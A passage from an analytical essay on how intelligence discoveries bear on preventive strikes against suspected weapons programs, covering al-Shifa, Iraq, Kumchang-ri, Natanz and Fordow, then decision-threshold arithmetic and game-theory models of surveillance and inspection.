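### Doubts before and after the strike

The 9/11 Commission's 2004 report cites a memo dated August 11, nine days before the strike, from Mary McCarthy, the National Security Council's senior director for intelligence, to Samuel Berger, the national security adviser. McCarthy told Berger that the government would need "much better intelligence" on the factory before seriously considering any options, and called the factory's link to bin Laden "rather uncertain at this point".

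Other officials were much surer. Two days before the embassy bombings, the White House counterterrorism staff had written that bin Laden "almost certainly has access to VX" from a plant in Sudan. Senior State Department officials thought they had independently reached a similar conclusion, but the commission found that both groups were probably relying on the same report. Clinton's advisers could easily have mistaken the two groups' agreement for confirmation.

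The State Department's intelligence bureau had strong doubts about the evidence. The New York Times later reported that after the strike the bureau's analysts told its head, Phyllis Oakley, that the case was inadequate. She asked them to check whether they had missed any intelligence, and they found nothing more.

Specialists on Africa elsewhere in the government were skeptical too. *Questions linger about a U.S. missile strike* reports that many of them had not been kept informed. The CIA invited several analysts to hear its scientists explain the sample, but only in response to criticism of the attack. Secrecy was harmful here in a way that it was not in the Syrian case. Hayden also limited access to the photographs of al-Kibar, but he assigned a team to try to prove that the building was something else. The commission's account of al-Shifa mentions no comparable exercise.

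American officials had reason to be careful with reports about Sudan. In a September 1998 House speech, *Disturbing New Details in Aftermath of U.S. Embassy Bombings*, the Kentucky congressman Ed Whitfield cited a New York Times reconstruction of the decision. The Times reported that the CIA had pulled its officers out of the country more than two years earlier. In January 1996 the CIA had also withdrawn over 100 reports of threats against Americans there, after deciding that an outside source had made them up.

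Berger told the commission that he worried instead about what would happen if he decided against the strike and somebody released nerve gas in the New York subway two weeks later. The Japanese sect Aum Shinrikyo had released nerve gas in the Tokyo subway in 1995. In an October 1998 article, excerpted by The Washington Times (2005), Berger called leaving the factory alone "the height of irresponsibility" given what officials knew. An official who reasons this way can support an attack on quite weak evidence, because even a small chance of a nerve gas attack outweighs the loss of a factory. But the same argument would have justified attacking any factory about which the CIA had a similar report.

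### What later samples showed

The factory's owner, a Sudanese businessman named Salah Idris, set out to prove the Americans wrong. His lawyers hired Thomas Tullius, the chairman of Boston University's chemistry department, to supervise a study. According to The New York Times' summary of the results, relayed by the email newsletter Iraq News (1999), investigators took 13 samples from the factory and its grounds in October 1998, and none contained EMPTA or EMPA, which forms when EMPTA breaks down.

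EMPA matters more than EMPTA because it should last far longer in soil, possibly for years. When one of the European laboratories that Idris's side used added EMPTA to Sudanese soil, its chemists could recover less than 2 percent after five days. Rouhi compares EMPA with a closely related breakdown product of the nerve agent sarin. British scientists found that product in a Kurdish village in Iraq four years after a chemical attack. If al-Shifa had made EMPTA in quantity, investigators should have had a good chance of finding EMPA there two months after the missiles hit.

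The experiment also suggests that almost all the EMPTA in the original sample should have disappeared if the CIA's laboratory tested the soil a month after the operative collected it. The laboratory might still have detected EMPTA because the soil contained a great deal of it at first, or because somebody froze the sample. It might also have misidentified the chemical. The government released no details that would let outside chemists choose between these explanations.

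Eric Reeves, a critic of the strike, complained that Benjamin and Simon had left out the Tullius study. Benjamin then rejected the study in The New York Review of Books, pointing out that Idris had paid for it while suing the United States, that Tullius had never visited the site, and that nobody had published the findings. Firefighters' hoses and the rainy season had also washed the ground repeatedly before anyone took samples.

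The strongest of these objections is that water could have washed the chemical away, since even a chemical that resists decay can run off. The objection is weaker for sheltered places, and *No evidence of chemical weapons at Sudan factory targeted by US* (McLaughlin, 1999), an article on a socialist website strongly opposed to the strike, reports that the investigators also sampled the factory's intact septic tank. The investigators' study can't rule out that someone once spilled EMPTA near the fence, but it is strong evidence against officials' public claim that al-Shifa manufactured it.

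An account from Jamal al-Fadl, a defector from al-Qaeda, could also salvage part of the American case. He testified in 2001 that in 1993 or early 1994 he had visited a building in Hilat Koko, another part of Khartoum, where he was told people were trying to make chemical weapons. Benjamin and Simon acknowledge that the United States might have hit the wrong building, but think it more likely that both sites were involved. Al-Fadl's secondhand account makes Sudanese interest in chemical weapons more credible, but provides almost no evidence about al-Shifa in 1998.

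### The defense in the archives

In the spring of 2000 the CIA disciplined officers over the accidental bombing of the Chinese embassy in Belgrade. Clinton read about it and asked whether the agency had also picked the wrong target in Sudan. Richard Clarke, the White House counterterrorism chief, and McCarthy prepared a reply for Berger to send, and it is now among Clinton's declassified papers (Clarke and McCarthy 2000, *Response to the President Concerning the Al-Shifa Target*). By then McCarthy, who had urged caution in 1998, thought the CIA's claim was, on balance, valid.

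The reply defends the strike on two main grounds, the soil sample and the agencies' judgment that al-Shifa was part of the Military Industrial Corporation. According to a later page, the agencies had based that judgment partly on the sample. If the sample was wrong or came from somewhere else, the judgment also lost most of its support.

The remaining evidence was mixed. One of bin Laden's money managers, who had defected to Saudi Arabia, claimed that bin Laden had invested in the factory, and another source said he owned it. The general manager lived in a house that had once been bin Laden's. Factory officials had also met Iraqis connected with Iraq's VX program, and Iraq was the only country known to have pursued the EMPTA process before the soil evidence became known. But al-Shifa had also signed a contract to sell Iraq veterinary medicines, so at least some of its Iraqi contacts had an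 ordinary explanation.

Clarke and McCarthy also admit that nobody in the government knew Idris owned the factory when the missiles hit it. Sources later described him as a financial front man for bin Laden, while a few others denied any link. Even when information that arrives after an attack shows that the attack was right, it cannot have been a reason for ordering it. These sources also came forward when the American government badly wanted to hear that Idris was guilty.

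No court tested the evidence. Idris and his company sued, but in *El-Shifa Pharmaceutical Industries Company v. United States of America* (2010) the federal appeals court in Washington dismissed the case, ruling that judges may not second-guess a president's decision to use force. The court assumed the owners' allegations were true, as courts do at that stage, so its opinion neither cleared the factory nor upheld the strike. The 9/11 Commission found that no independent evidence had emerged to support the CIA's assessment, although Clinton, Berger and the other leading participants still believed they had been right.

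### What the sample did and did not decide

The embassy bombings triggered the strike, not the soil sample from Khartoum. The CIA had its laboratory result by about July, but the United States did not attack Sudan then. After the bombings, Clinton's advisers quickly agreed on cruise missiles. The strike was set for August 20 because the CIA had learned that terrorist leaders, probably including bin Laden, would gather near the Afghan town of Khost that day. The United States would have launched missiles that day even without the soil sample.

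The EMPTA sample helped planners choose the target. They had also listed a tannery in Sudan that they thought belonged to bin Laden. Clinton removed it because he saw little point in killing uninvolved people for so small a result. He left al-Shifa on the list because destroying it might prevent bin Laden from getting nerve gas. Without the sample, it is hard to see why anyone would have proposed bombing al-Shifa, a medicine factory that Idris's company said made more than half of Sudan's pharmaceuticals. The CIA knew that it made medicines, but Berger and the cabinet officials did not.

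Clinton told Congress that the strikes were a response to an "imminent threat" of further terrorism. American officials had evidence of other plots, but according to Pillar none of it pointed to a specific plan to use chemicals. The claim of preemption is at least arguable for the strikes on the camps, but the attack on al-Shifa was preventive.

The 9/11 Commission thought that the weakness of the al-Shifa evidence, the failure to kill bin Laden, and the accusation that Clinton was distracting attention from a sex scandal probably affected later decisions about using force against al-Qaeda. Berger denied feeling constrained. If the commission is right, a poorly supported strike in 1998 made it harder to act on better evidence afterwards.

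### Iraq, where inspectors were already looking

In the October 2002 estimate *Iraq's Continuing Programs for Weapons of Mass Destruction*, US intelligence agencies judged that Iraq had chemical and biological weapons and would probably have a nuclear weapon within the decade if left alone. The United States invaded in March 2003. Its search teams found no stockpiles and concluded that Iraq had ended its nuclear program in 1991.

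Much of the mistaken case against Iraq before the 2003 invasion rested on two discoveries. The first was that Iraq had tried to buy thousands of high-strength aluminum tubes. Most US intelligence agencies thought the tubes were for centrifuges, but specialists at the Department of Energy correctly thought them better suited to artillery rockets. The second came from an Iraqi defector in Germany, code-named Curveball, who made up a story about mobile laboratories for producing biological weapons.

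The State Department's intelligence bureau dissented again, saying that the known activities did not make "a compelling case" that Iraq was pursuing a comprehensive nuclear weapons program. The Carnegie Endowment for International Peace has compared this view with the estimate's nuclear claims. Beck (2005), in *The Bureau of Intelligence and Research and Washington Politics*, asks why the bureau did not persuade the rest of the intelligence community, given that it had also been right about Vietnam. A fair test of whether presidents should simply listen to the bureau would also count the threats it wrongly doubted, because a habitual skeptic will look prescient whenever the evidence turns out to be false.

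Iraq differs from the other cases because inspectors were in the country and could check. They returned in November 2002, and on March 7, 2003, ElBaradei told the Security Council that three months of inspections had found no evidence that Iraq had revived its nuclear program. The United States invaded less than two weeks later. Inspections can prevent a war only if the government considering one is willing to believe a negative result, and the estimate already contained a reason to discount such a result. In it, the agencies judged that they were "seeing only a portion of Iraq's WMD efforts", so an empty site could mean that Iraq had hidden something well.

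The false evidence probably did more to justify the war than to prompt it. The tubes had come to light in 2001. The agencies wrote the estimate in a few weeks in September 2002 because senators had asked for one. By then, the Bush administration was already making its public case against Saddam Hussein. This fits Debs and Monteiro's argument that the September 11 attacks changed how much uncertainty American leaders would tolerate.

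### The tunnels at Kumchang-ri

In August 1998, the month of the al-Shifa strike, the American press reported that intelligence agencies suspected North Korea of building a secret nuclear site inside a mountain at Kumchang-ri (also spelled Geumchang-ri). This evidence was also indirect. According to NTI's *Geumchang-ri Underground Facility*, workers had dug out so much earth that the space might hold a reactor or a reprocessing plant. Nearby dams and a pipeline looked capable of supplying cooling water.

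The suspicion was at least as serious as the one about al-Shifa. North Korea had agreed in 1994 to freeze its plutonium production at Yongbyon, and a hidden reactor would have meant that it was cheating. But North Korea, unlike Sudan, could retaliate on a large scale. When Clinton considered bombing Yongbyon in 1994, his advisers told him that a war could kill enormous numbers of people in South Korea, whose capital is within range of North Korean artillery.

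The United States also had aid to offer. North Korea was suffering a famine, and the 1994 agreement gave it fuel oil and the promise of two power reactors. North Korean officials first said that the tunnels were for storing food and asked for $300 million to let Americans inspect them. The two governments reached a deal in March 1999. The United States promised help with growing potatoes, according to the Arms Control Association, and continued to send food, which it insisted was purely humanitarian. NTI puts the food that North Korea received after the inspection at 600,000 tons, worth about $300 million.

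Fourteen American officials and technical experts went to North Korea in May 1999. The State Department's statement, reprinted in Disarmament Diplomacy's *US Verdict on North Korean Facility* (1999), says they examined the site for three days. They found a large network of empty tunnels, most of them still bare rock. According to the Federation of American Scientists' summary, the team concluded that the tunnels were unsuitable for a Yongbyon-type plutonium reactor and poorly designed for a reprocessing plant.

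This left open what the site had been for. Disarmament Diplomacy's *US Reassured on Suspect Site as Perry Visits North Korea* (1999) reports the department's spokesman as saying that construction had not reached the stage when relevant equipment would have arrived. North Korea had also had months during the negotiations to change its plans. The shape of the tunnels is better evidence than their emptiness, because workers can remove equipment overnight but cannot easily shrink a cavern. A second American team visited in May 2000 and found the site unchanged, according to the Washington File's *State Department Release on Visit to North Korean Facility* (2000).

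The American agencies were probably wrong about Kumchang-ri, but it was reasonable to suspect that North Korea was hiding something. In 2002 the United States accused it of secretly working on uranium enrichment, and in 2010 North Korean officials showed a visiting American scientist a finished enrichment plant at Yongbyon. Bombing the tunnels in 1998 would have risked a war to destroy an empty site, and it would not have affected the enrichment work.

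### Natanz and Fordow

On August 14, 2002, an Iranian exile group announced in Washington that Iran was building two secret nuclear sites, at Natanz and Arak. The Natanz site was an enrichment plant, with a smaller pilot plant and underground halls large enough for about 50,000 centrifuges. The discovery was correct and at least as important as that of al-Kibar, but no government bombed the plant in response.

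Inspectors could visit Natanz because Iran had a legal defense. As a member of the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, Iran had accepted IAEA inspections, but the rules then in force for Iran required it to tell the agency about a new plant only 180 days before bringing in nuclear material. It could therefore claim that it did not yet have to declare Natanz. ElBaradei toured the site in February 2003 and saw centrifuges already installed in the pilot plant. Inspectors then found other activities that Iran had failed to declare, but by then Iran was already cooperating. Assad had no such defense because he had denied having anything to declare, and he kept denying it until he fell.

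There was also plenty of time, because Iran was years away from enriching uranium on a large scale, and an enrichment plant doesn't become too dangerous to bomb once it starts running, as a reactor does. Britain, France and Germany persuaded Iran to suspend enrichment in October 2003. The suspension broke down, and Iran announced its first successful enrichment at Natanz in April 2006. Around 2009 and 2010, a computer worm called Stuxnet, widely attributed to the United States and Israel, destroyed roughly 1,000 centrifuges there. The discovery therefore did lead to a kind of attack, but it was covert, came years later and killed nobody.

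American, British and French intelligence agencies had watched for some time as Iran built Fordow, its second enrichment plant, under a mountain near the city of Qom, and they kept quiet. On September 21, 2009, Iran told the IAEA in a short letter that it was building a new plant. Western officials believed Iran had learned that the plant had been discovered. Four days later, President Barack Obama and the leaders of Britain and France announced the discovery together at a summit in Pittsburgh.

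The plant had room for about 3,000 centrifuges. That was far too few to fuel a power reactor but enough to make material for about one bomb a year, which made Iran's claim of a peaceful purpose hard to believe. Inspectors visited that October, before Iran had installed any centrifuges.

Disclosure worked better against Fordow than it would have against al-Kibar because Fordow's chief value to Iran was its secrecy. Once inspectors were visiting regularly, Iran could not enrich uranium to weapons grade there without a serious risk of being caught, even without a strike on the site. The announcement also helped Obama win Russian and Chinese votes for new sanctions in June 2010. In Syria, Olmert had expected publicity to help Assad protect the al-Kibar reactor.

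Waiting gave Iran time to finish the Fordow plant, which it later used to enrich uranium to 20 percent and then to 60 percent. Israeli leaders complained that a site so deep underground would soon be beyond the reach of their bombs, and the United States eventually attacked it in June 2025 with the largest conventional bombs it had. A supporter of early strikes could argue that bombing a half-built Fordow in 2009 would have been easier. An opponent could reply that inspectors knew what was happening there for sixteen years and lost their access when it was bombed. Which argument is stronger depends largely on what Iran does with the uranium that nobody can now account for.

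### A discovery that made war less likely

The National Intelligence Council found in 2007 that Iran had halted warhead work, but it had only moderate confidence that the work had not resumed by mid-2007. It attributed the halt mainly to international pressure, which suggested that diplomacy and sanctions could influence Iran's leaders.

In December 2007, three months after Israel bombed al-Kibar, the White House published the main findings of a National Intelligence Estimate, which judged that Iran had halted its nuclear weapons program in 2003. The discovery came from intelligence that the agencies already held, so nobody had to persuade Iran to open a site. The government published the findings for political reasons. Its officials had spent two years telling the public that Iran was determined to build a bomb, and they would have looked dishonest if the new judgment had leaked.

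The estimate had a considerable effect on Bush, at least as he remembered it. He wrote in his memoir that he could not have explained bombing the nuclear facilities of a country that his own intelligence agencies said had no active weapons program. He had given Olmert nearly the same reason for not bombing al-Kibar. Even without the estimate, it is far from certain that he would have attacked Iran, since he was fighting two wars and had already rejected one Israeli request.

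Later evidence has mostly supported the finding. In 2015 the IAEA concluded that Iran had run a coordinated weapons effort until the end of 2003, and that some related studies continued afterwards but did not grow into a comparable program. Critics fairly complained about the estimate's emphasis, because Iran kept enriching uranium while the press reported that it had stopped its weapons program. Even so, a correct discovery can weaken the case for force, and a study limited to attacks would miss discoveries that did so.

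### What a statistical study can separate

*Targeting Nuclear Programs in War and Peace* (Fuhrmann and Kreps, 2010) provides the most systematic evidence on why governments attack nuclear programs. It covers every case the two political scientists could find between 1941 and 2000 in which a state struck another's nuclear facilities or seriously considered doing so. The attacks that were only considered include Clinton's deliberations about Yongbyon in 1994 and American plans in the early 1960s to stop China's bomb, which a list of air raids would leave out.

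Actual attacks are rare. Fuhrmann's *Preventive War and the Spread of Nuclear Programs* counts more than a dozen times since 1941 that states targeted nuclear facilities or materials in countries without nuclear weapons. Several of these attacks came during wars that had begun for other reasons, such as the Allied raids on heavy-water production in Norway during the Second World War.

The study tests whether a state is more likely to attack another country's nuclear program, or consider doing so, when it feels especially threatened by the prospect of that country getting a bomb. It measures this threat by whether the two states have fought violently before, whether the country with the program is highly autocratic, and how far apart their foreign policies are. It compares this explanation with arguments that states are deterred by the harm an attack could bring them.

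Fuhrmann and Kreps find that threat matters a good deal. They write that neither the prospect of retaliation nor international condemnation seems to hold states back, and that states will accept serious consequences if they fear what a particular rival would do with nuclear weapons. Their estimate for past violent conflict is 2.845, with a standard error of about 1.006. This implies a 95 percent interval from roughly 0.9 to 4.8, so the direction of the effect is fairly certain but its size is not. Another team later reran the analysis with their data and code and got the same number. The rerun rules out a calculation error, but it does not test whether other reasonable ways of classifying the cases would change the result.

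The result fits Israel and Syria, which had fought several wars. It fits Bush's 2007 decision not to strike Syria less well, because his advisers' fear of another war was one of the main reasons for that decision. But a single case cannot refute a statistical tendency, and a Syrian bomb threatened the United States much less than it threatened Israel.

The study cannot be used to determine whether discoveries or milestones set the dates of attacks, because past wars, autocracy and differences over foreign policy change slowly. These factors help to explain why Israel would bomb a Syrian reactor and Sweden would not, but they were much the same in 2006, when Israel left al-Kibar alone, as in 2007, when Israel bombed it. A researcher could add a measure of how far each program had advanced, but it would be based on what historians know now rather than what the attacker believed at the time.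 For al-Kibar, it would show steady construction from 2001 onwards but would not register the week in March 2007 when Dagan brought the photographs to Olmert.

The estimated effect of past conflict may include some of the effect of discovery. States that have fought each other spy on each other more, so they are more likely to find a hidden program. The Mossad followed Syrian officials to Vienna because Syria was an enemy. If enmity leads to attacks partly by leading to discoveries, a study that doesn't measure what states knew will attribute the whole effect to threat.

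To separate a program's progress from a rival's discovery of it, researchers would need to know at least when the program reached a milestone, when each rival found out, and how confident that rival was. Such records exist for a few cases, mostly decades old, and even the most important dates can be disputed, such as the date of the first photographs of al-Kibar.

### The discoveries that nobody bombed

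Starting with an attack and working backwards makes discovery look like a powerful cause of war, because it leaves out every alarming report that led to a letter, an inspection or no action. Governments rarely bomb a weapons program they know nothing about, so a historian who uses this method will nearly always find alarming intelligence shortly before the attack.

At least three discoveries that were essentially correct did not lead to an attack. American officials worked out in 1960 that Israel was building a reactor at Dimona, and responded with questions and then with visits. In 1977 a Soviet satellite photographed what looked like a nuclear test site in South Africa's Kalahari Desert, and the Soviet Union told the United States. Western governments put pressure on South Africa, which abandoned its preparations at the site. Taiwan shut down a reactor under American pressure in 1988, after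 a scientist who had been spying for the CIA fled to the United States.

Israel and Taiwan were friends of the United States, which helps to explain its restraint. Fuhrmann and Kreps measure this kind of difference. But Iran in 2002 and North Korea in 1998 were not friends, and Washington didn't bomb them in response to those discoveries either. In each case it had time, some means of pressure, and a way to get people inside or make the other government answer in public. Israel had little time at al-Kibar and no promising way to make Assad answer.

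These cases cannot show how often discoveries lead to force, since historians remember them because something notable happened. The true share is probably lower than any list would suggest, because an attack is harder to hide than a decision to do nothing. Western agencies knew about Fordow well before they announced it. If Iran had not written to the IAEA in September 2009, they might have kept watching for years without telling anyone.

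## When is one piece of evidence enough to justify a strike?

Israel and the United States studied the same photographs of al-Kibar in 2007, but only Israel attacked. Both governments could have read the photographs correctly and still made different decisions, because how much proof a government needs depends on what it would lose by doing nothing and what it would lose by attacking mistakenly.

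### The strike threshold

Let p be the probability that a weapons program exists at a suspected site, and let L be the loss that a strike would avert if it does. Let C be the loss the attacker incurs by striking, whether or not the program exists, including the risk of a wider war. Let F be the additional loss if the site has no program. L, C and F have to be in the same units, however rough.

A government that does nothing expects to lose pL. One that strikes pays C for certain and F with probability 1 − p. Striking is the better choice when

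pL > C + (1 − p)F,

which is the same as

p > (C + F)/(L + F).

The right-hand side is the strike threshold, which falls as L grows and rises with C and F. If C is greater than L, the threshold is above 100 percent and no evidence could justify an attack. L is easy to exaggerate, because a strike seldom removes a danger permanently. If the target could rebuild in three years, L is only the value of a three-year delay.

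### A worked example

The figures in this example are invented. Two allied governments suspect that a building in a hostile country contains a reactor. One government, the neighbor, borders that country, and the other, the distant ally, is an ocean away. Both put the chance of a reactor at 10 percent. Then a spy brings photographs that are 100 times more likely to turn up if the building is a reactor than if it is not.

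The figure of 100 is a likelihood ratio. It measures the strength of the evidence separately from what anyone believed beforehand, and Bayes' rule combines the two. A prior chance of 10 percent means odds of 1 to 9, and multiplying by 100 gives odds of 100 to 9, or about 92 percent.

A reactor might not be for weapons, though. If both governments think there is a 70 percent chance that a reactor in that country would be for weapons, then p is 70 percent of 92 percent, or about 64 percent, up from 7 percent before the photographs.

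Suppose that C is 20 and F is 10 for both governments, but that the loss from a bomb would be 100 for the neighbor and only 30 for the distant ally. The neighbor should strike if the probability is above 27 percent, and the ally only if it is above 75 percent. The photographs raise the probability well above the neighbor's threshold but not to the ally's, although the two governments agree on every fact and construction has not advanced. A third government that valued the loss at 1,000 would have a lower threshold than either.

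| Loss averted (L) | Threshold | Before the photographs (p = 7%) | After the photographs (p = 64%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 75% | No strike | No strike |
| 100 | 27% | No strike | Strike |
| 1,000 | 3% | Strike | Strike |

With these values, the photographs trigger an attack only if L is between about 37 and 419. A government with less at stake would not attack even after seeing them, and one with more at stake would already have attacked on suspicion. A discovery is therefore most likely to trigger a strike when the attacker fears the program a good deal, but not enough to attack on suspicion alone.

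Better photographs would not be enough to justify a strike by the distant ally. Even if it became certain that the building was a reactor, p would rise only to 70 percent, still below the ally's threshold. The ally needs evidence about the reactor's purpose. Finding a reprocessing plant would be enough if such a plant were twice as likely to exist alongside a weapons reactor as alongside a civilian one, because p would then rise from 70 to about 82 percent. Bush's stated position in 2007 was similar to the ally's.

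### The price of another month

A government that has just enough evidence to meet its threshold for a strike can attack or keep collecting evidence. More evidence may prevent a mistake, but the secret may leak in the meantime. If the risk of a leak is 5 percent a month, the chance of keeping the secret for six months is about 74 percent (0.95^6).

Suppose a leak would let the target protect the site from any later strike. If the neighbor attacks at once, it expects to lose about 24, which is 20 for the strike plus a 36 percent chance of losing another 10. If it knew the truth, it would strike only a real program and expect to lose about 13. Knowing the truth would therefore reduce its expected loss by about 11. But a leak would leave the neighbor exposed to the full danger, with an expected loss of 64. With these numbers, another month of collection is worthwhile only if it has at least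 a one-in-five chance of settling the question.

The distant ally would lose nothing from a leak, because it was not going to attack on a p of 64 percent anyway, so it should accept any chance of better evidence. Two governments can therefore disagree about whether to delay even when they agree about the evidence and the risk of a leak.

Milestones affect the calculation by changing the costs. Suppose that bombing a running reactor would spread radioactive material and raise C from 20 to 90. The neighbor's threshold would jump from 27 to 91 percent on the day the reactor started. Evidence that justified a strike in September might not justify one in November, so the neighbor would have a deadline for acting on it.

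### Looking harder

How soon an intelligence agency finds a hidden weapons program depends on its effort as well as luck. An agency with a 2 percent chance of finding the program each month will take 50 months on average, but only 25 if it raises that chance to 4 percent. An attack could then come two years earlier without any change in the program. It is therefore risky to infer from a run of strikes that more countries are building weapons, since the attackers may have hired more analysts.

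Searching more buildings also turns up more false alarms. Suppose analysts screen 200 suspicious buildings, one of which is a reactor, and 1 percent of the innocent buildings look just as incriminating as the reactor. The analysts should expect to flag about two innocent buildings along with the reactor, so each flagged building has roughly a one-in-three chance of being the reactor. That puts p at about 23 percent, too low to justify a strike even for the neighbor.

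The evidence against each flagged building is just as strong as the photographs were, but the analysts started from a probability of half a percent rather than 10 percent. A prime minister who sees only the alarming file, and never hears how many unremarkable ones the analysts went through to find it, will probably think the case is stronger than it is.

### When the target expects to be watched

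A government deciding whether to build a bomb thinks about what its rivals will notice, and the rivals know this. The discussion so far has left this out by treating the target as passive. Political scientists and economists have used game theory to work out what happens when both sides anticipate each other. They look for an equilibrium, a set of strategies in which neither side could do better by changing only its own.

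In Debs and Monteiro's model, a strong state gets an imperfect signal of whether a weaker one has secretly armed, then decides whether to attack. If the weaker state never armed, the strong state would have no reason to attack, so the weaker one could arm safely. If the weaker state always armed, the strong state would always attack, and arming would be pointless. Both sides therefore have to be unpredictable, so the possibility of secret arming can lead to war, and the strong state sometimes attacks a country that has built nothing.

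In this model, a mistaken war is a risk the strong state knowingly takes, because a policy of waiting for proof would encourage the weaker state to build weapons. This result depends on governments in effect choosing their actions at random, and Coe (2012), in *Economic Origins of War and Peace*, is uncertain whether such strategies are realistic. The model also has no stages of development, so a discovery can reveal that a program exists but not how far it has come.

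### Suspicion that grows without news

*A Dynamic Theory of Nuclear Proliferation and Preventive War* (Bas and Coe 2016) models a state bargaining with a rival whose nuclear program must clear two technical hurdles. In each period, the rival has probability ε of clearing the first hurdle and, once past it, probability λ of clearing the second and getting the bomb. The observing state sometimes learns which stage the program has reached and otherwise learns nothing.

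If the observer is willing to fight over a program known to be in its second stage, two events can set off an attack. The observer may learn that the rival has reached that stage. Or it may go so long without news that it attacks on suspicion alone. In the online appendix, Bas and Coe derive how suspicion grows. After i periods without news, the probability that the program has reached the second stage is

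S/[(1 − ε)^i + S],

where S is the sum, for j from 1 to i, of (1 − ε)^(i−j) × ε × (1 − λ)^j. The term (1 − ε)^i is the chance that the program is still stuck at the first hurdle. S is the chance that it has cleared the first but not the second.

In a hypothetical case where ε is 20 percent and λ is 10 percent, the observer's suspicion is 18 percent after one silent period, 43 percent after three, 59 percent after five and 80 percent after ten. An observer who attacks once suspicion reaches 60 percent would do so after the sixth silent period, without having detected anything.

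If the two values are swapped, so that the first hurdle is the harder one, suspicion never passes 44 percent, however long the silence lasts. A program that had cleared the harder hurdle would probably have produced a bomb by now, so the absence of a bomb suggests that the program hasn't cleared it. Whether silence is alarming therefore depends on which step is hardest. For nuclear weapons, that is usually making the fissile material, which suggests that years without news of an enrichment effort should worry an observer less than years without news of weaponization in a country that already has the uranium.

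Chance largely decides when the attack comes. Two countries with identical programs may have different outcomes because one cleared a hurdle early or because a spy got lucky. Coe reports that, in simulations with an earlier version of the model, better intelligence makes the observer wait longer and start fewer mistaken wars. A country that can clear the first hurdle quickly is less likely to end up with a bomb, because the observer expects fast progress and attacks sooner.

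Coe offers Israel's attack on the Syrian reactor as an example of an observer that strikes when it learns that a program has reached the second stage. The example fits only loosely, because the observer in the model knows all along that its rival is trying to build a bomb and is unsure only of its progress, whereas Israel did not know in 2006 that Syria had a reactor at all. The same assumption limits the kinds of mistaken war that can occur in the model. Unless the two sides have made a deal, the rival is always trying to build a bomb, so the observer can attack a program that is less advanced than it feared but never a country that has no program.

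### How better intelligence changes both sides

*Attacking the unknown weapons of a potential bomb builder* (Jelnov, Tauman and Zeckhauser, 2017) models a suspect state that can build a bomb, build nothing, or build nothing and prove it by opening its facilities to inspectors. Some governments would accept inspectors to avoid an attack, while others would lose so much face by doing so that they would rather be attacked. The rival cannot tell which kind it is dealing with. Its intelligence system reports "bomb" or "no bomb" and is right with a probability that both sides know. The rival follows the threshold rule, attacking if the chance of a bomb is high enough.

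Jelnov and colleagues find that a government with excellent intelligence attacks less readily, even though it can trust its reports. If its intelligence is mediocre and the suspect badly wants a bomb, the government attacks after every report of a bomb and sometimes after a report that there is none. A government with very good intelligence never attacks after a negative report and sometimes holds back even after a positive one.

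In one numerical example, the intelligence system is right 80 percent of the time and the rival attacks in 73 percent of cases. Even when the suspect has built nothing but refused inspection, and the system has correctly reported that there is no bomb, the rival attacks 37.5 percent of the time.

This follows from what the rival believes. In the example, a suspect that refuses inspection is building a bomb 82 percent of the time. A negative report that is wrong one time in five lowers that probability only to 53 percent, which is exactly the rival's threshold for striking. The report was correct, but it was not reliable enough to outweigh the suspect's refusal of inspection.

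If the system's accuracy rises to 95 percent and nothing else changes, the paper's formulas imply that the suspect builds a bomb only about 6 percent of the time, because it would probably be caught, and the overall chance of an attack falls to about 9 percent. Because bombs are now so rare, a report of one is almost as likely to be an error as a discovery. After such a report, the rival again puts the chance of a bomb at 53 percent, and about one time in ten it does nothing.

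The suspect gains from this too. Jelnov and colleagues point out that it might want to leak accurate information to its enemy, which would be less burdensome than admitting inspectors. But while intelligence is still mediocre, a slight improvement encourages the suspect to build, because the rival becomes more willing to believe negative reports, which the system sometimes issues by mistake.

The deterrent effect requires the suspect to know how good its enemy's spies are. Assad evidently did not know, since he let an official take a computer containing photographs of his reactor to Vienna. The model also assumes that the suspect cannot influence the reports, so it does not account for camouflage such as the false walls at al-Kibar.

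### Why an innocent state might refuse inspectors

A government with nothing to hide may still have good reason to refuse inspectors, as Coe and Vaynman (2019) explain in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*. In their model, a state could arm in secret, and a rival could respond by attacking or by arming itself. If the state accepts monitoring, the rival has a better chance of noticing any cheating, but inspectors also learn things that would be useful in a war, such as where the state's commanders are housed.

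A deal must meet two conditions. The rival must be likely enough to catch cheating that cheating is not worthwhile, and the inspectors must not learn so much that the rival would rather attack than keep the deal. If no level of inspection access meets both conditions, the two sides will not reach a deal, even though both would be better off with one.

The faster a state could arm, the more access its rival needs. For another invented example, suppose a secret bomb would be worth three times as much to the arming state as the rewards of the deal, and ignore the cost of building it. If a secret program has a 10 percent chance of succeeding in each period, the rival needs a 22 percent chance of noticing it in that period. If the program's chance of success is 20 percent and the rewards stay the same, the rival needs a 50 percent chance of noticing it.

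The main nuclear example is Iraq before 2003. Saddam Hussein's Special Security Office was responsible for both concealing the weapons programs and keeping Saddam alive. His palaces were big enough to hide a laboratory, but he also lived in them. The United States was trying to overthrow him, and the CIA had placed people in earlier inspection teams and reportedly used their visits to coordinate with coup plotters. On captured recordings, Saddam and his officials discuss whether granting the inspectors' latest request would endanger the regime.

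American leaders took Saddam Hussein's obstruction of inspectors as a sign that he had weapons. The strength of that evidence depends on how often an innocent ruler would also obstruct them. Suppose a guilty ruler would obstruct inspectors 95 percent of the time, and the Americans initially thought guilt and innocence equally likely. If only 10 percent of innocent rulers would obstruct, his obstruction raises the probability of guilt to 90 percent. If 80 percent of innocent rulers who feared a coup would obstruct, the probability rises only to 54 percent.

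Jelnov and colleagues think Saddam may have wanted Iran and his own army to believe he had the weapons. Coe and Vaynman reject that explanation as a misreading by postwar investigators. The dispute matters less for the decision to attack than it might seem, because on either account Saddam had strong reasons to refuse even if he had no weapons, so his refusal was weak evidence that he had them.

Inspecting for weaponization is harder and more intrusive than inspecting for fissile material production. Inspectors can watch the few large plants that make fissile material without seeing much else, but weapons work could be going on at any of a country's military bases. To have the same chance of finding it, inspectors would have to visit far more places and would see many more secrets. A government would hesitate to open a site like Parchin, where Iran also made missile propellant, even if it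 had nothing nuclear there.

Better-designed inspections can sometimes avoid this problem. For a 1987 treaty banning certain missiles, American negotiators proposed a sensor at a Soviet factory that could detect whether a missile leaving the plant was of a banned type without revealing the design of the others. Another solution is a neutral inspectorate that reports only whether a state is complying, but the state has to trust the inspectors, and Saddam had good reason not to trust them.

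In this model, a state that is not arming never sets off an alarm. But real inspectors find ambiguous traces, so an innocent government might also refuse inspectors for fear of a false accusation.

### Evidence that somebody wanted found

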